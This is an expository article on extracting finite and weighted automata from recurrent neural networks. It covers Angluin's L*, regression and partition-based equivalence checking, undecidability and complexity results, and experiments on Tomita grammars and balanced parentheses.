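# Using regression to check an extracted automaton against a neural network

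## Learning an automaton by asking questions

Automaton extraction is the construction of a small finite-state machine that behaves like a trained neural network. The network reads a sequence of symbols, called a word, one symbol at a time (such as the system calls of a program or the bases in a strand of DNA) and returns a verdict or a number. One family of extraction methods comes from query learning, a branch of theoretical computer science in which an algorithm builds an automaton by asking questions about the system it has to imitate. Running the network is enough to answer a question about a single word, but not to establish whether a proposed automaton is right on every word. In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020) proposed a substitute for this second kind of answer. They use regression, the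 statistical prediction of numbers from other numbers, to relate the network's internal state to the automaton's.

### Automata and recurrent networks

A word is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet Σ. The empty word is ε, and uv is the word u followed by the word v. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has finitely many states, one of which is the start state and some of which are accepting. For each state and symbol, there is exactly one next state. The DFA accepts a word if reading it from the start state ends in an accepting state, and rejects it otherwise.

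A weighted finite automaton (WFA) returns a real number instead of a verdict. With n states it consists of an initial vector α and a final vector β, both of length n, and an n × n matrix A_σ for each symbol σ. On the word w = σ₁σ₂…σₖ it computes

δ_A(w) = αᵀ A_σ₁ A_σ₂ … A_σₖ  and  f_A(w) = δ_A(w) · β.

The vector δ_A(w) is the configuration of the WFA after it reads the word w, with one weight for each state. A DFA's configuration can be written the same way, with a 1 at the current state and 0 everywhere else. A WFA has no single current state, because several states can have nonzero weights at once, and those weights can be negative. In a three-state example from Okudono and colleagues, the configuration after the word ba is (50, −14, 7), and its dot product with the final vector (0, −1, 1) gives the output 21.

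A recurrent neural network has the same overall structure as a WFA. It starts from an initial state, a vector of d real numbers. A transition function g_R maps the current vector and the next symbol to a new vector, and an output function β_R maps the last vector to a number. The vector after reading w is the network's hidden state δ_R(w), and the network's output is f_R(w) = β_R(δ_R(w)). A WFA updates its state by multiplying by a matrix, whereas g_R may be any function and in practice is nonlinear, with thousands of trained parameters.

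That is much of the reason for wanting an automaton instead. A person can draw a small automaton and follow its transitions. Model checkers, programs that verify whether a system can ever reach a forbidden state, have long-established algorithms for finite-state machines. The theory of WFAs also defines distances between automata, so an analyst could measure how far apart two networks are by comparing their extracted WFAs. WFAs are also fast to run because they compute their outputs with matrix products. In the experiments of Okudono and colleagues, the networks took about 30 milliseconds per word on average and the extracted WFAs about 0.023, a factor of roughly 1,300, although the networks ran on a graphics processor and the WFAs did not. These advantages are useful only if the automaton behaves like the network.

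### Angluin's L*

Finding the smallest DFA consistent with a fixed sample of labelled words is NP-hard (Balle and Mohri, *Learning Weighted Automata*), so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) let the algorithm choose questions to put to a teacher, meaning whoever or whatever answers them. A membership query asks whether a word belongs to the target language. An equivalence query proposes a complete DFA and asks whether it accepts exactly the words in the target language. If it doesn't, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a word on which the DFA and the target language disagree. With both kinds of query, Angluin's algorithm L* learns any regular language (any language that some DFA accepts) exactly.

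L* stores the teacher's replies in an observation table. Rows are labelled by access words and columns by test words, and the entry at row u and column v is the teacher's reply for the word uv. If two access words have different rows, appending some test word to each gives different replies, so no correct DFA can send both access words to the same state. Distinct rows can therefore serve as states.

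In this example, the target language is the set of words over the single letter a whose length is a multiple of three. The table starts with ε as its only row and only column, and the entry is "yes". To yield a DFA, a table must be closed, meaning that for each access word u and each symbol σ, the row of uσ equals the row of some access word. Otherwise, the transition from u on σ would have no destination state. The word a gets "no", which differs from the row of ε, so a becomes an access word too. The word aa also gets "no", the same row as a, so the table is now closed.

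The DFA read off from this table, the hypothesis, has two states. The start state accepts, and the letter a leads from it to a rejecting state that loops on itself. An equivalence query might return the counterexample aaa, which the hypothesis rejects although it is in the target language. The algorithm adds every suffix of aaa as a column. The rows of a and aa now differ under the test word a, because aa is outside the language and aaa is inside it. So aa becomes an access word, the row of aaa equals the row of ε, and the closed table gives the correct DFA, a cycle of three states.

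Angluin's original algorithm also checks the table for a second property, consistency. The variant with suffixes needs only closedness, and van Heerdt, Kupke and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Weighted Automata over Principal Ideal Domains*, prefer it for weighted automata, where consistency is awkward to check. In this variant, each counterexample adds at least one new distinct row to the table, and the table cannot have more distinct rows than the smallest correct DFA has states, so the loop must end. According to the University of Oxford lecture notes *DFA learning*, the number of queries is polynomial in the number of states of the smallest DFA and the length of the longest counterexample.

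Membership queries alone are not enough. Infinitely many regular languages agree with any finite set of replies, as explained in a lecture from the University of Warsaw, so an algorithm that only queries single words can never confirm that it has finished.

### From equal rows to combinations of rows

When the target assigns a real number f(w) to each word, the table contains numbers and the test for a new state has to change. Two words that lead a WFA to different configurations may not require a new state, because one configuration can be a linear combination of others. The weighted version of L* therefore relaxes closedness, so that the row of uσ only has to be a linear combination of existing rows instead of equal to one of them. Okudono and colleagues take this version from Balle and Mohri, and it goes back to work by Bergadano and others in the 1990s.

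This rule is based on the Hankel matrix of f, an infinite table with a row and a column for every word, whose entry at row u and column v is f(uv). An observation table is a finite block of this matrix. By a theorem of Michel Fliess, which Balle and Mohri prove in full, the Hankel matrix has finite rank if and only if some WFA computes f exactly, and the rank then equals the smallest number of states such a WFA can have.

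One direction takes a line. If a WFA with n states computes f, then

f(uv) = (αᵀ A_u)(A_v β),

where A_u is the product of the matrices for the symbols of u. The left factor consists of n numbers that depend only on u (it is the configuration after u), and the right factor consists of n numbers that depend only on v. The infinite matrix is thus the product of a matrix with n columns and a matrix with n rows, and its rank is at most n.

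For the other direction, suppose that the rank is n and choose n access words, ε among them, whose rows form a basis. (If f is zero everywhere there is nothing to learn.) Every other row is then a unique combination of these, and the coefficients are the automaton:

- α has a 1 in the place of ε and 0 elsewhere;
- β is the column of ε, that is, the value f(u) for each access word u;
- the row of A_σ that belongs to u holds the coefficients that express the row of uσ in terms of the access words' rows.

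In matrix form, if H is the block for the access words and H_σ the block for the same words with σ appended, then A_σ solves A_σ H = H_σ.

### A worked example

Van Heerdt and colleagues illustrate the method with the function f(aʲ) = 2ʲ − 1 over the one-letter alphabet, whose values run 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. With the test words ε and a, the first rows of its Hankel matrix are these:

| | ε | a |
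|---|---|---|
| **ε** | 0 | 1 |
| **a** | 1 | 3 |
| **aa** | 3 | 7 |

The rows (0, 1) and (1, 3) are linearly independent, so a WFA for f needs at least two states. The row for aa is a linear combination of these two, since (3, 7) = −2 · (0, 1) + 3 · (1, 3). Every later row is too, because f(aʲ⁺²) = 3f(aʲ⁺¹) − 2f(aʲ) for every j. The rank is therefore two, and two states suffice.

The recipe gives α = (1, 0) and β = (0, 1). Appending a to ε gives the access word a itself, so the top row of A_a is (0, 1). Appending a to a gives aa, so the bottom row holds the coefficients just found, (−2, 3). Reading one letter takes a configuration (x, y) to (−2y, x + 3y), and the output is the second component:

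| Word | Configuration | Output |
|---|---|---|
| ε | (1, 0) | 0 |
| a | (0, 1) | 1 |
| aa | (−2, 3) | 3 |
| aaa | (−6, 7) | 7 |

The WFA correctly outputs 2³ − 1 = 7 on aaa, although aaa contributed only one entry to the table. After j letters the configuration is (2 − 2ʲ, 2ʲ − 1), so the WFA is correct on words of every length.

L* does not find the correct automaton on its first try, because it starts with only the column ε and not the column a. In the column ε, the row of ε has the entry 0, a has 1 and aa has 3. Since 3 = 3 · 1, the table is closed, and the hypothesis multiplies by three at each letter after the first. This hypothesis is right on ε, a and aa, the only words queried so far, but wrong on every longer word. It gives 9 on aaa, where the target gives 7, and 19,683 on the word of ten letters, where the target gives 1,023. The error comes from the row of ε, whose only entry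 is 0. Adding any multiple of that row leaves the sum unchanged, so the table cannot determine its correct coefficient, −2. After the suffixes of the counterexample aaa are added as columns, the row of ε is (0, 1, 3, 7). Only the coefficients −2 and 3 now fit, and the next equivalence query returns "yes". The whole run takes membership queries on six different words and two equivalence queries.

The configuration depends on the automaton as well as on the function. Van Heerdt and colleagues give another two-state WFA for 2ʲ − 1, in which the start state keeps its weight of 1 and passes a copy to the other state, which doubles its own weight at each letter. After aaa, its configuration is (1, 7) rather than (−6, 7), but its output is still 7. Balle and Mohri show that an invertible matrix converts any minimal WFA for a function into any other minimal WFA for it, so the two configurations differ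 only by a change of coordinates. A method that predicts configurations from hidden states, as regression does, therefore predicts them in the coordinates of one particular WFA.

Requiring the automaton to be in one state at a time would not help either. Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues (2024), in *An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages*, stay closer to Angluin and merge two access words only when one row is a multiple of the other. Their algorithm works with kinds of weight that do not allow subtraction, which the linear version needs, but it learns only functions that a deterministic weighted automaton can compute. No such automaton can compute 2ʲ − 1. In the row of aʲ, the ratio of the second entry to the first is 3 for j = 1, 7/3 for j = 2 and 15/7 for j = 3. This ratio never repeats, so no row is a multiple of another and every word would need its own state. With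 linear combinations, two states are enough. Kaznatcheev and Panangaden (2020), in *Weighted automata are compact and actively learnable*, give an algorithm that uses linear combinations and needs a number of queries polynomial in the size of the minimal WFA.

### The network as teacher

Now let the teacher be a recurrent network R, so that the target function is f_R. The learner needs only the network's outputs, and each membership query takes one run of the network on one word. With 20 access words, 20 test words and an alphabet of ten symbols, the table and the extensions that closedness requires have at most 4,400 entries. Filling them takes a little over two minutes at 30 milliseconds a run. A trained network only approximates any regularity it has learned, so rows that should be linearly dependent are only approximately so. The learner therefore treats small singular values of the table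 as zero.

Equivalence queries are harder to answer. When the target is a known finite automaton, standard algorithms decide whether it agrees with the hypothesis. Even for an unknown target, a bound on the number of states would be enough, because the Hankel matrix of a WFA with n states reaches its full rank on the rows and columns labelled by words shorter than n, so a teacher could test exhaustively. A recurrent network comes with no such bound, and it may compute a function that no WFA can, however many states the WFA has. *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning* (Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, 2025), a proposal not yet tested in experiments, still names the equivalence query as the main obstacle and notes that equivalence between a WFA and a recurrent network is undecidable.

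The remaining step is to search for a counterexample and, at some point, stop. Kaznatcheev and Panangaden mention random sampling as a replacement for an absent teacher. Okudono and colleagues use the hidden state to choose which words to try, so they call their view of the network "almost a black-box". Either search can stop too early. In the worked example, stopping after words of two letters would have meant wrongly accepting the tripling automaton as equivalent to the target.

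## Why exact equivalence with a neural network cannot be checked

A search for a word on which two automata differ can stop at a known length. The tripling automaton and the correct automaton for 2ʲ − 1 have two states each, and any two WFAs of that size that agree on all words of up to three letters agree on every word. But for one common class of recurrent networks, no algorithm can decide equivalence with an automaton, even one that can inspect every weight.

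### Comparing two automata

Hopcroft and Karp's 1971 algorithm checks whether two DFAs are equivalent by first assuming that their start states are. Equivalent states must have equivalent successors under each symbol, so for each symbol the algorithm merges the two successors into one set, then repeats this for their successors. If an accepting state ends up in the same set as a rejecting one, the DFAs differ. If the algorithm runs out of pairs to merge without this happening, they accept the same words. Every merger reduces the number of sets by one, so DFAs with n and m states allow at most n + m − 1 mergers. Heemstra, Martens and Wijs (2025), in *Evaluating Massively Parallel Algorithms for DFA Minimisation, Equivalence Checking and Inclusion Checking*, attribute the algorithm's almost linear running time to the data structure that keeps track of the sets. *Testing the Equivalence of Regular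 Languages* (2009) gives this time as about k(n + m) steps for an alphabet of k symbols.

A WFA can have infinitely many configurations, so following pairs of them might never end. The way out is linear algebra. Kiefer (2020), in *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata*, joins two WFAs with n₁ and n₂ states into a single one with n₁ + n₂ states, whose output is the difference between theirs. The two are equivalent if this difference is 0 on every word. A configuration of the joined automaton is just the two separate configurations side by side:

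| Word | Correct automaton | Tripling automaton | Difference in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| a | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| aa | (−2, 3) | (0, 3) | 0 |
| aaa | (−6, 7) | (0, 9) | −2 |

The first three joined configurations all give a difference of 0. The fourth is linearly independent of them and gives a difference of −2. If it had been a linear combination of the first three, its difference would have been the same combination of zeros, and so 0. The same would have held for every longer word, and the search could have stopped with the answer "equivalent". For two two-state WFAs, the joined configurations have four entries, so at most four of them can be linearly independent, and the search never needs words of more than three letters.

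If two WFAs with n₁ and n₂ states differ, they differ on some word of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 symbols. With rational weights, checking whether they are equivalent takes on the order of |Σ|(n₁ + n₂)³ arithmetic operations, where |Σ| is the number of symbols in the alphabet. For two 20-state WFAs over ten symbols, that is about 640,000 operations.

### The halting problem inside a network

In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved that equivalence between a recurrent language model and a probabilistic automaton (a WFA whose weights are probabilities) is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer, rational weights and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers by 0. After each symbol, such a network gives a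 probability to every possible next symbol and to an end marker. The value of a word is the product of the probabilities given to its symbols and to the end marker that follows them.

1. The halting problem asks whether a given Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, ever stops on a given input. No algorithm decides this for all machines and inputs.
2. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in 1995 that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine. The machine's memory takes the form of two stacks of bits, and a single hidden unit holds each stack as a fraction with one base-four digit per bit. The network carries out a step of the simulation for each letter it reads. The alphabet needs only one letter, a, which serves as a clock.
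3. Another hidden unit holds 0 while the machine runs and switches to 1 when it stops. The output layer uses this signal as the score of the letter a and keeps the score of the end marker at 0. As long as the signal is 0, both have probability 1/2, and the word of j letters has the value 1/2ʲ⁺¹. When the signal is 1, the probabilities are 2/3 for a and 1/3 for the end marker.
4. The automaton has a single state, with weight 1/2 for reading an a and final weight 1/2. It too gives the word of j letters the value 1/2ʲ⁺¹.
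5. If the machine never halts, network and automaton agree on every word. If the signal first appears after ten letters, the network gives the ten-letter word 1/3,072 and the automaton gives it 1/2,048. An algorithm for equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem.

*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) had used nearly the same construction to show that the equivalence of two such networks is undecidable. Because probabilistic automata are a kind of WFA, the result also covers WFAs. It also holds for networks that compute their output from the last hidden state alone. The proof in that case uses a network that outputs the halting signal and compares it with the WFA that returns 0 on every word.

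The proof assumes exact arithmetic with unlimited digits. The weights can be short fractions, and Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, assumes finite precision for them. The hidden values need the unlimited digits, because each further bit on a stack adds two binary digits to the number that stores it. The proof also uses a hand-made network. The theorem rules out a method that is right for every ReLU network, but it doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to compare with an automaton. Marzouk and de la Higuera leave the question open for the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent activations, although they cite a 1993 result by Kilian and Siegelmann that sigmoid networks can also simulate Turing machines.

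An algorithm can always detect that a network and an automaton differ, but none can always confirm that they are equivalent. Running both on all words in order of length will eventually reveal any difference, but we can't know in advance how long that will take. For two WFAs with n₁ and n₂ states, the shortest counterexample has length at most n₁ + n₂ − 1, so testing all words up to that length decides equivalence. No such limit can be computed for a network and an automaton, because it would make their equivalence decidable, which it is not.

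No algorithm can compute the distance between an extracted WFA and its network for every network in this class. The distance between two functions is 0 exactly when they are equal, so such an algorithm would also decide equivalence, which is undecidable. It is also undecidable whether the network gives a value above some threshold to any word that a given DFA accepts. If the DFA describes forbidden sequences, a direct safety check of the network would have to determine this.

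### Weaker questions about the same networks

Agreement on all words of up to m letters is decidable, since there are finitely many such words, but Marzouk and de la Higuera show that deciding it is EXP-hard, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. Their construction again uses a one-letter alphabet, so there are only m + 1 words to test. However, a limit m with 60 binary digits fits on one line and stands for about 10¹⁸ steps of the simulated machine.

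Allowing small differences doesn't make the problem decidable either. Chen and colleagues turn any Turing machine into a network that gives every word a value below 0.12 if the machine never halts, and gives some word a value of at least 0.25 if it does. Checking whether this network stays within 0.2 of the automaton that always returns 0 would therefore solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

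If the machine never halts, the values of all finite words add up to less than 0.15, and the remaining probability goes to sequences that never end. If the network instead defines a true probability distribution, the values of all finite words add up to 1. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that it is then decidable whether the network and a probabilistic automaton that also defines a true distribution differ by more than c on any word. The algorithm compares the two values for one word after another. It stops with "yes" if it finds a difference above c, and with "no" once the words it has tried carry at least 1 − c of the probability under both the network and the automaton. Every other word then has a value between 0 and c in both, so no difference among them can exceed c. Repeating this with different values of c approximates the maximum difference as closely as one likes.

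For the automaton that gives the word of j letters the value 1/2ʲ⁺¹, the seven shortest words have 127/128 of the total probability, which is enough for c = 0.01. With a two-letter alphabet, the probability can be spread over many more words. If each word of length j has the value 0.2 · 0.4ʲ, the algorithm has to go through more than a million words of up to 20 letters for the same c.

This result has limited use for several reasons. Chen and colleagues prove that it is undecidable whether a ReLU network defines a true distribution, and they give an example of a two-layer network, trained to a local optimum, that does not. Even for true distributions, the length of the most probable word can exceed every computable function of the network's size, so we cannot state a time limit for the algorithm in advance. The maximum difference in probability is also a weak check on long words, because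 their probabilities are tiny. In the halting construction, the two values for the ten-letter word differ by 1/6,144, far below a tolerance of 0.01. The result also does not apply to networks that return a verdict or a score for each word, because they do not define a distribution over words.

Combining a true distribution, a tolerance and a length limit still leaves an NP-hard problem, for which no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Marzouk and de la Higuera reduce from 3-SAT, the problem of finding truth values for n variables that satisfy k clauses of three literals each, where a literal is a variable or its negation. They read a word of n zeros and ones as a choice of truth values. The automaton contains two chains of states for each clause and gives a word of length n a higher value the more clauses it satisfies. The network ignores everything but the length of the word.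 With suitable weights, the two differ on a word of length n by

0.6 · 0.4ⁿ · s/k,

where s is the number of satisfied clauses, and by less on all other words.

For the formula (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃ or x₄), the word 0010 satisfies both clauses and gives a difference of about 0.015. The word 0100 satisfies only the first clause and gives half that difference. So some word gives a difference above 0.01 exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies the formula.

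The network in this proof has no memory, so the hardness extends to LSTMs and GRUs, the gated recurrent architectures in common use. But the network computes the function 0.2 · 0.4ʲ, which a one-state WFA can also compute. The difficulty comes entirely from the automaton, and the same question would be NP-hard for two automata, even though their exact equivalence is easy to check. An automaton extracted from a trained network need not encode a logical formula in this way.

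### Networks with finite precision

Real networks store numbers with finite precision. A hidden state of 200 numbers with 32 bits each has 6,400 bits and can take at most 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ values, which is more than 10¹⁹²⁶. Such a network is a finite-state machine, so the halting argument does not apply to it. It is also a WFA, with one state for each possible hidden state and the network's outputs as its final vector. By Kiefer's bound, a WFA with n states either agrees with the network everywhere or differs from it on some word of at most 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ + n − 1 letters. Equivalence is therefore decidable in principle, but enumerating the states is infeasible, because a computer that examined a billion hidden states per second would examine only about 2⁵⁵ of them in a year.

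A cleverer algorithm might avoid the enumeration, but the known results are discouraging. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) study a family of recurrent models whose state update is linear. They ask whether a model accepts any word, which is the same as asking whether it differs from the DFA that rejects everything. If the model is in the same state at two positions in an accepted word, it also accepts the word with the letters between those positions removed. From this, they derive that the shortest accepted word has at most 2^(2Ldb) letters for a model with L layers of d numbers with b bits each.

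An algorithm can search letter by letter for a word on which the network and the automaton disagree, and it needs little memory because it stores only the current state and a counter. But for models in which the update depends on the current symbol, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like the equivalence of nondeterministic finite automata, and all known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. This result holds even with six bits per number, so lowering the precision doesn't help much. If the input includes a limit on the word's length, written in unary, the problem is NP-complete.

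Alsmann and Lange also show that the problem remains undecidable without the high precision of the stack encoding, even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the word's length. In their proof, the word encodes a run of a two-counter machine, and the model only has to check it. A counter that goes up by at most one per letter needs about 20 bits for a word of a million letters. With a fixed number of bits the problem becomes decidable, but a 32-bit counter overflows only after about four billion letters.

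Similar limits apply to transformers, which do not work through a single recurrent state. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) reports that whether a transformer encoder accepts at least one word is undecidable with logarithmically growing precision, and decidable but hard with fixed precision. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) finds that deciding whether two transformers are equivalent is EXPSPACE-complete when they are restricted so that each position attends to exactly one other, so any algorithm needs exponential memory in the worst case.

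### What queries alone cannot exclude

All these results concern an algorithm that has the network's full description. A learner restricted to membership queries could not confirm equivalence even with unlimited computing power, because more than one function always fits a finite set of answers.

The problem arises even with very small targets. A DFA over the letters a and b that accepts only one secret word of length 20 has 22 states: one for each of the word's 21 prefixes, from ε to the full word, and one rejecting state for all other words. If the hypothesis is the one-state DFA that rejects every word, Hopcroft and Karp's algorithm needs at most 22 mergers to detect the difference when given both DFAs. With membership queries alone, a checker has to search for the secret word among 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidates of length 20, and each "no" eliminates only one. After 100,000 different candidates,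 the chance of having found the word is less than 10%.

At 30 milliseconds per query, trying every candidate word takes almost nine hours. For a secret word of length 40, the DFA has 42 states and the same search takes more than a thousand years. A learner that does not know the length cannot finish, because a DFA that rejects every word would also produce a long run of "no" answers. L* avoids this search only through its equivalence query. The target and the first hypothesis disagree only on the secret word, so the teacher has to return it as the first counterexample.

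Someone who could see the secret-word DFA's state after each letter would need to follow only 44 transitions, two from each of its 22 states, to know the whole machine. A neural network's hidden state is much harder to interpret because it is a vector of numbers, with nothing to show which vectors count as the same state. Still, unlike a single output, it carries information about words that nobody has run yet.

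### Three relaxations

In practice, extraction methods replace exact equivalence with a weaker condition. One option is to allow an output tolerance e, so that a word counts as a counterexample only if the two outputs differ by at least e. This is almost unavoidable with real-valued outputs, because a small WFA will rarely match a network exactly. However, the tolerance does not reduce the number of words to check.

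Another relaxation is to choose a probability distribution over words and measure how often the network and the automaton disagree on words drawn from it. Random samples can then provide a PAC guarantee, a bound on the error rate that holds with high probability. However, rare words barely affect the error rate. The reject-everything DFA has an error rate of less than one in a million against the secret-word DFA under the uniform distribution on words of length 20, even though it rejects the only word the secret-word DFA accepts.

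A length limit makes the set of words finite, and if the words are short and the alphabet is small, one can test them all. But with 15 letters there are 15²⁰, or about 3.3 × 10²³, words of length 20, and testing them at 30 milliseconds each would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ years. With a length limit, one must therefore also choose which words to test, for example by using the network's hidden state, which is unavailable if the network is a strict black box.

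## Comparing a yes-or-no network with a partition of its hidden states

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) applies L* to recurrent networks that accept or reject each word. To choose which words to test, its algorithm groups the hidden states into finitely many cells, builds a second automaton from the cells and searches for words on which this automaton and the L* hypothesis disagree. The algorithm doesn't use the network's weights, so it works with any recurrent architecture, but it isn't a black-box method because it has to read the hidden state after every letter. Okudono and colleagues later adapted the algorithm to networks with real-valued outputs.

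### An automaton made of cells

A partition assigns every possible hidden state to one cell. To turn the cells into a DFA, Weiss and colleagues use a procedure that Omlin and Giles published in 1996. The cell that contains the network's initial hidden state becomes the start state. From that hidden state, the procedure runs the network on each letter of the alphabet and records which cells the new hidden states fall into. It repeats this from the first hidden state to reach each new cell, and stops when it finds no new cells. That first hidden state determines whether the whole cell accepts and which cell each letter leads to. The result is always a DFA, but it is reliable only if all hidden states in a cell behave alike.

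Omlin and Giles divided each coordinate of the hidden state into equal intervals. Even two intervals per coordinate give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, cells when there are 50 coordinates. Later methods used clustering instead, such as k-means, which groups a sample of hidden states around k centres. In both cases the user fixes the partition before extraction begins, and nothing corrects a cell that mixes different behaviours. Weiss and colleagues start with a single cell and split it only when the network's classifications show that it is too coarse.

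### Two kinds of conflict

To answer an equivalence query, the algorithm explores the cells and follows the same words through the hypothesis. L* always proposes a minimal DFA, in which no two states are equivalent. So if the cell automaton is equivalent to the hypothesis, each cell must match exactly one hypothesis state, though several cells may match the same state because the cell automaton need not be minimal. The exploration can reveal two kinds of conflict.

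A classification conflict occurs when the exploration reaches a word that the network and the hypothesis classify differently. The algorithm returns this word to L* as a counterexample.

In a clustering conflict, two words w₁ and w₂ lead to the same cell but to different states of the hypothesis. Since the hypothesis is minimal, there is a suffix s such that it accepts one of the words w₁s and w₂s and rejects the other. The algorithm finds s by following both states in parallel until their verdicts differ. The cell automaton gives w₁s and w₂s the same verdict, so it and the hypothesis cannot both be right. Running the network on the two words settles the matter:

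- If the hypothesis is wrong about w₁s or w₂s, that word is a counterexample.
- If the hypothesis is right about both, the network treats w₁ and w₂ differently. Their hidden states do not belong in the same cell, so the algorithm splits it and starts the exploration again.

The algorithm keeps its cells from one equivalence query to the next. If it has several counterexamples, it returns the shortest, because long ones often made the hypothesis much larger without making it more general.

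Suppose that a network has perfectly learned the language from the earlier L* example, the words over the letter a whose length is a multiple of three. The first hypothesis again has two states and accepts only ε. At first there is only one cell, so ε and a share a cell but lead to different states. The empty suffix separates these states. The network accepts ε and rejects a, as the hypothesis does, so the algorithm splits the cell. What happens next depends on the hidden state after aa:

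- If it falls into the cell of ε, there is a second clustering conflict. The network and the hypothesis both reject aa, so the algorithm splits again. With three cells, the exploration continues to aaa, which the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. The algorithm returns aaa, and L* can correct its hypothesis.
- If it falls into the cell of a, there is no conflict. The exploration has already covered this cell, so it ends there, and the algorithm accepts the two-state hypothesis without ever trying aaa.

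### Splitting one cell at a time

The algorithm splits a cell with a support-vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups of points by as wide a margin as possible. One group is the single hidden state that caused the conflict, and the other is the hidden states that reached the cell earlier. The boundary may be curved, so it can enclose a region around the new hidden state. With only one hidden state on each side, as in the first split of the example, the boundary lies halfway between them and aa joins the nearer one.

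Each split turns one cell into two and leaves the others unchanged, so the number of cells grows slowly, whatever the size of the hidden state. If the SVM separates the new hidden state from only some of the earlier ones, later conflicts can lead to further splits.

With so few cells, however, the algorithm can easily stop too early. The risk is greatest when the hypothesis has a single state, because a cell then cannot match two different states. The exploration checks only ε and the one-letter words, finds no clustering conflict and ends. If the network accepts only a single 20-letter word, the algorithm would wrongly conclude that it rejects everything.

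As a precaution, Weiss and colleagues supply one word that the network accepts and one that it rejects, and the algorithm checks both at every equivalence query. For the secret-word network, someone would have to supply the secret word itself. As a second precaution, they make the first split much finer than the later ones. They choose the ten coordinates in which the new hidden state differs most from the average of the earlier ones and split each halfway between the new value and the average, which makes up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells.

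The journal version is *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2022). For small regular languages, it replaces the two supplied words with 100 random words of up to ten letters, which the algorithm tries before it accepts a hypothesis. Without these words and the fine first split, the algorithm accepted most first hypotheses immediately, and the accuracy of the extracted DFAs fell sharply.

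### What the method guarantees

The algorithm runs the network on a word before returning it as a counterexample, so every counterexample is real. L* therefore adds a state only when the network's classifications require one, and the extracted DFA never has more states than the network's language needs. Every split is likewise justified by two actual words that share a suffix but that the network classifies differently.

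But if the exploration ends without a conflict, this proves only that the hypothesis and the cell automaton are equivalent. Both can still differ from the network, as they do on aaa in the second case of the example. This happened in the 2018 experiments, where one of 54 extractions ended with a two-state DFA for a network trained on a five-state language, despite the precautions.

The exploration might also never end. A network may have learned a language that no DFA accepts, or one that only a very large DFA accepts. Weiss and colleagues therefore set a time limit. When it runs out, they return the last hypothesis rather than the cell automaton, which was often less accurate.

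### Experiments on small languages

The usual benchmark for DFA extraction is the Tomita grammars, seven languages over the symbols 0 and 1 that date from 1982. One of them consists of all words without three consecutive zeros. The largest of their minimal DFAs has only five states. In 2018, Weiss and colleagues extracted the correct DFA for each language from a trained network in under two seconds.

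For the journal version, they generated 30 random DFAs with five or ten states and trained six networks on each, three LSTMs and three GRUs. Each of the 180 extractions had a 30-second time limit. When the networks had learned their language perfectly, the extracted DFAs agreed with them on all test words, which were up to 1,000 letters long. The results were worst for the smallest LSTMs on ten-state languages. These networks had an average accuracy of 91%, and the DFAs agreed with them on about 90% of words but had 68 states on average, which can make them hard to read.

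Partitions fixed in advance performed worse on the same networks. Splitting each coordinate in two often failed to produce a complete DFA within 500 seconds, and some of the incomplete DFAs had 100,000 states. K-means clustering matched the new method on GRUs trained on the smaller languages but was much less accurate on LSTMs and on ten-state languages.

A simpler alternative is to ignore the hidden state and look for counterexamples among random words. This works on easy languages. Weiss and colleagues report that random sampling, with up to 1,000 words per equivalence query, also found the correct DFA for many of the random languages and for all seven Tomita grammars, taking about ten seconds per grammar.

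The difference shows on balanced parentheses, a language in which every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one and the letters a to z may appear anywhere. No DFA accepts exactly this language, but a DFA can accept it up to a fixed nesting depth. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on about 44,600 words each, with nesting up to depth 11, until both classified all their training words correctly. They then ran L* for 400 seconds with each method of finding counterexamples. The random sampler tried up to 1,000 words of each length, shortest first.

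| Network | Search for counterexamples | Counterexamples found | Greatest nesting depth | Agreement with network on training words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Partition | 10 | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random sampling | 2 | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | Partition | 9 | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random sampling | 3 | 3 | 94.19% |

L* learned one more level of nesting from nearly every counterexample. For the GRU, the partition led to the word (()) in 1.2 seconds, while the sampler took 32.6 seconds to find (()i)ma, which has the same parentheses. With 28 equally likely symbols, about one random seven-letter word in 22,000 contains exactly these four parentheses in this order. Each further level requires two more parentheses in the right places. A sampler that drew parentheses more often would have done better, but the user would have to know what the network had learned before designing one.

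The partition also exposed errors in networks that had seemed perfect. One of the GRU's ten counterexamples is an unbalanced word that the network accepts. Another LSTM had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words. Within five seconds, the algorithm found that this network accepts 25.net, which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one supplied at the start. The algorithm did not extract a useful automaton from this network either. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a DFA with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training words was close to chance.

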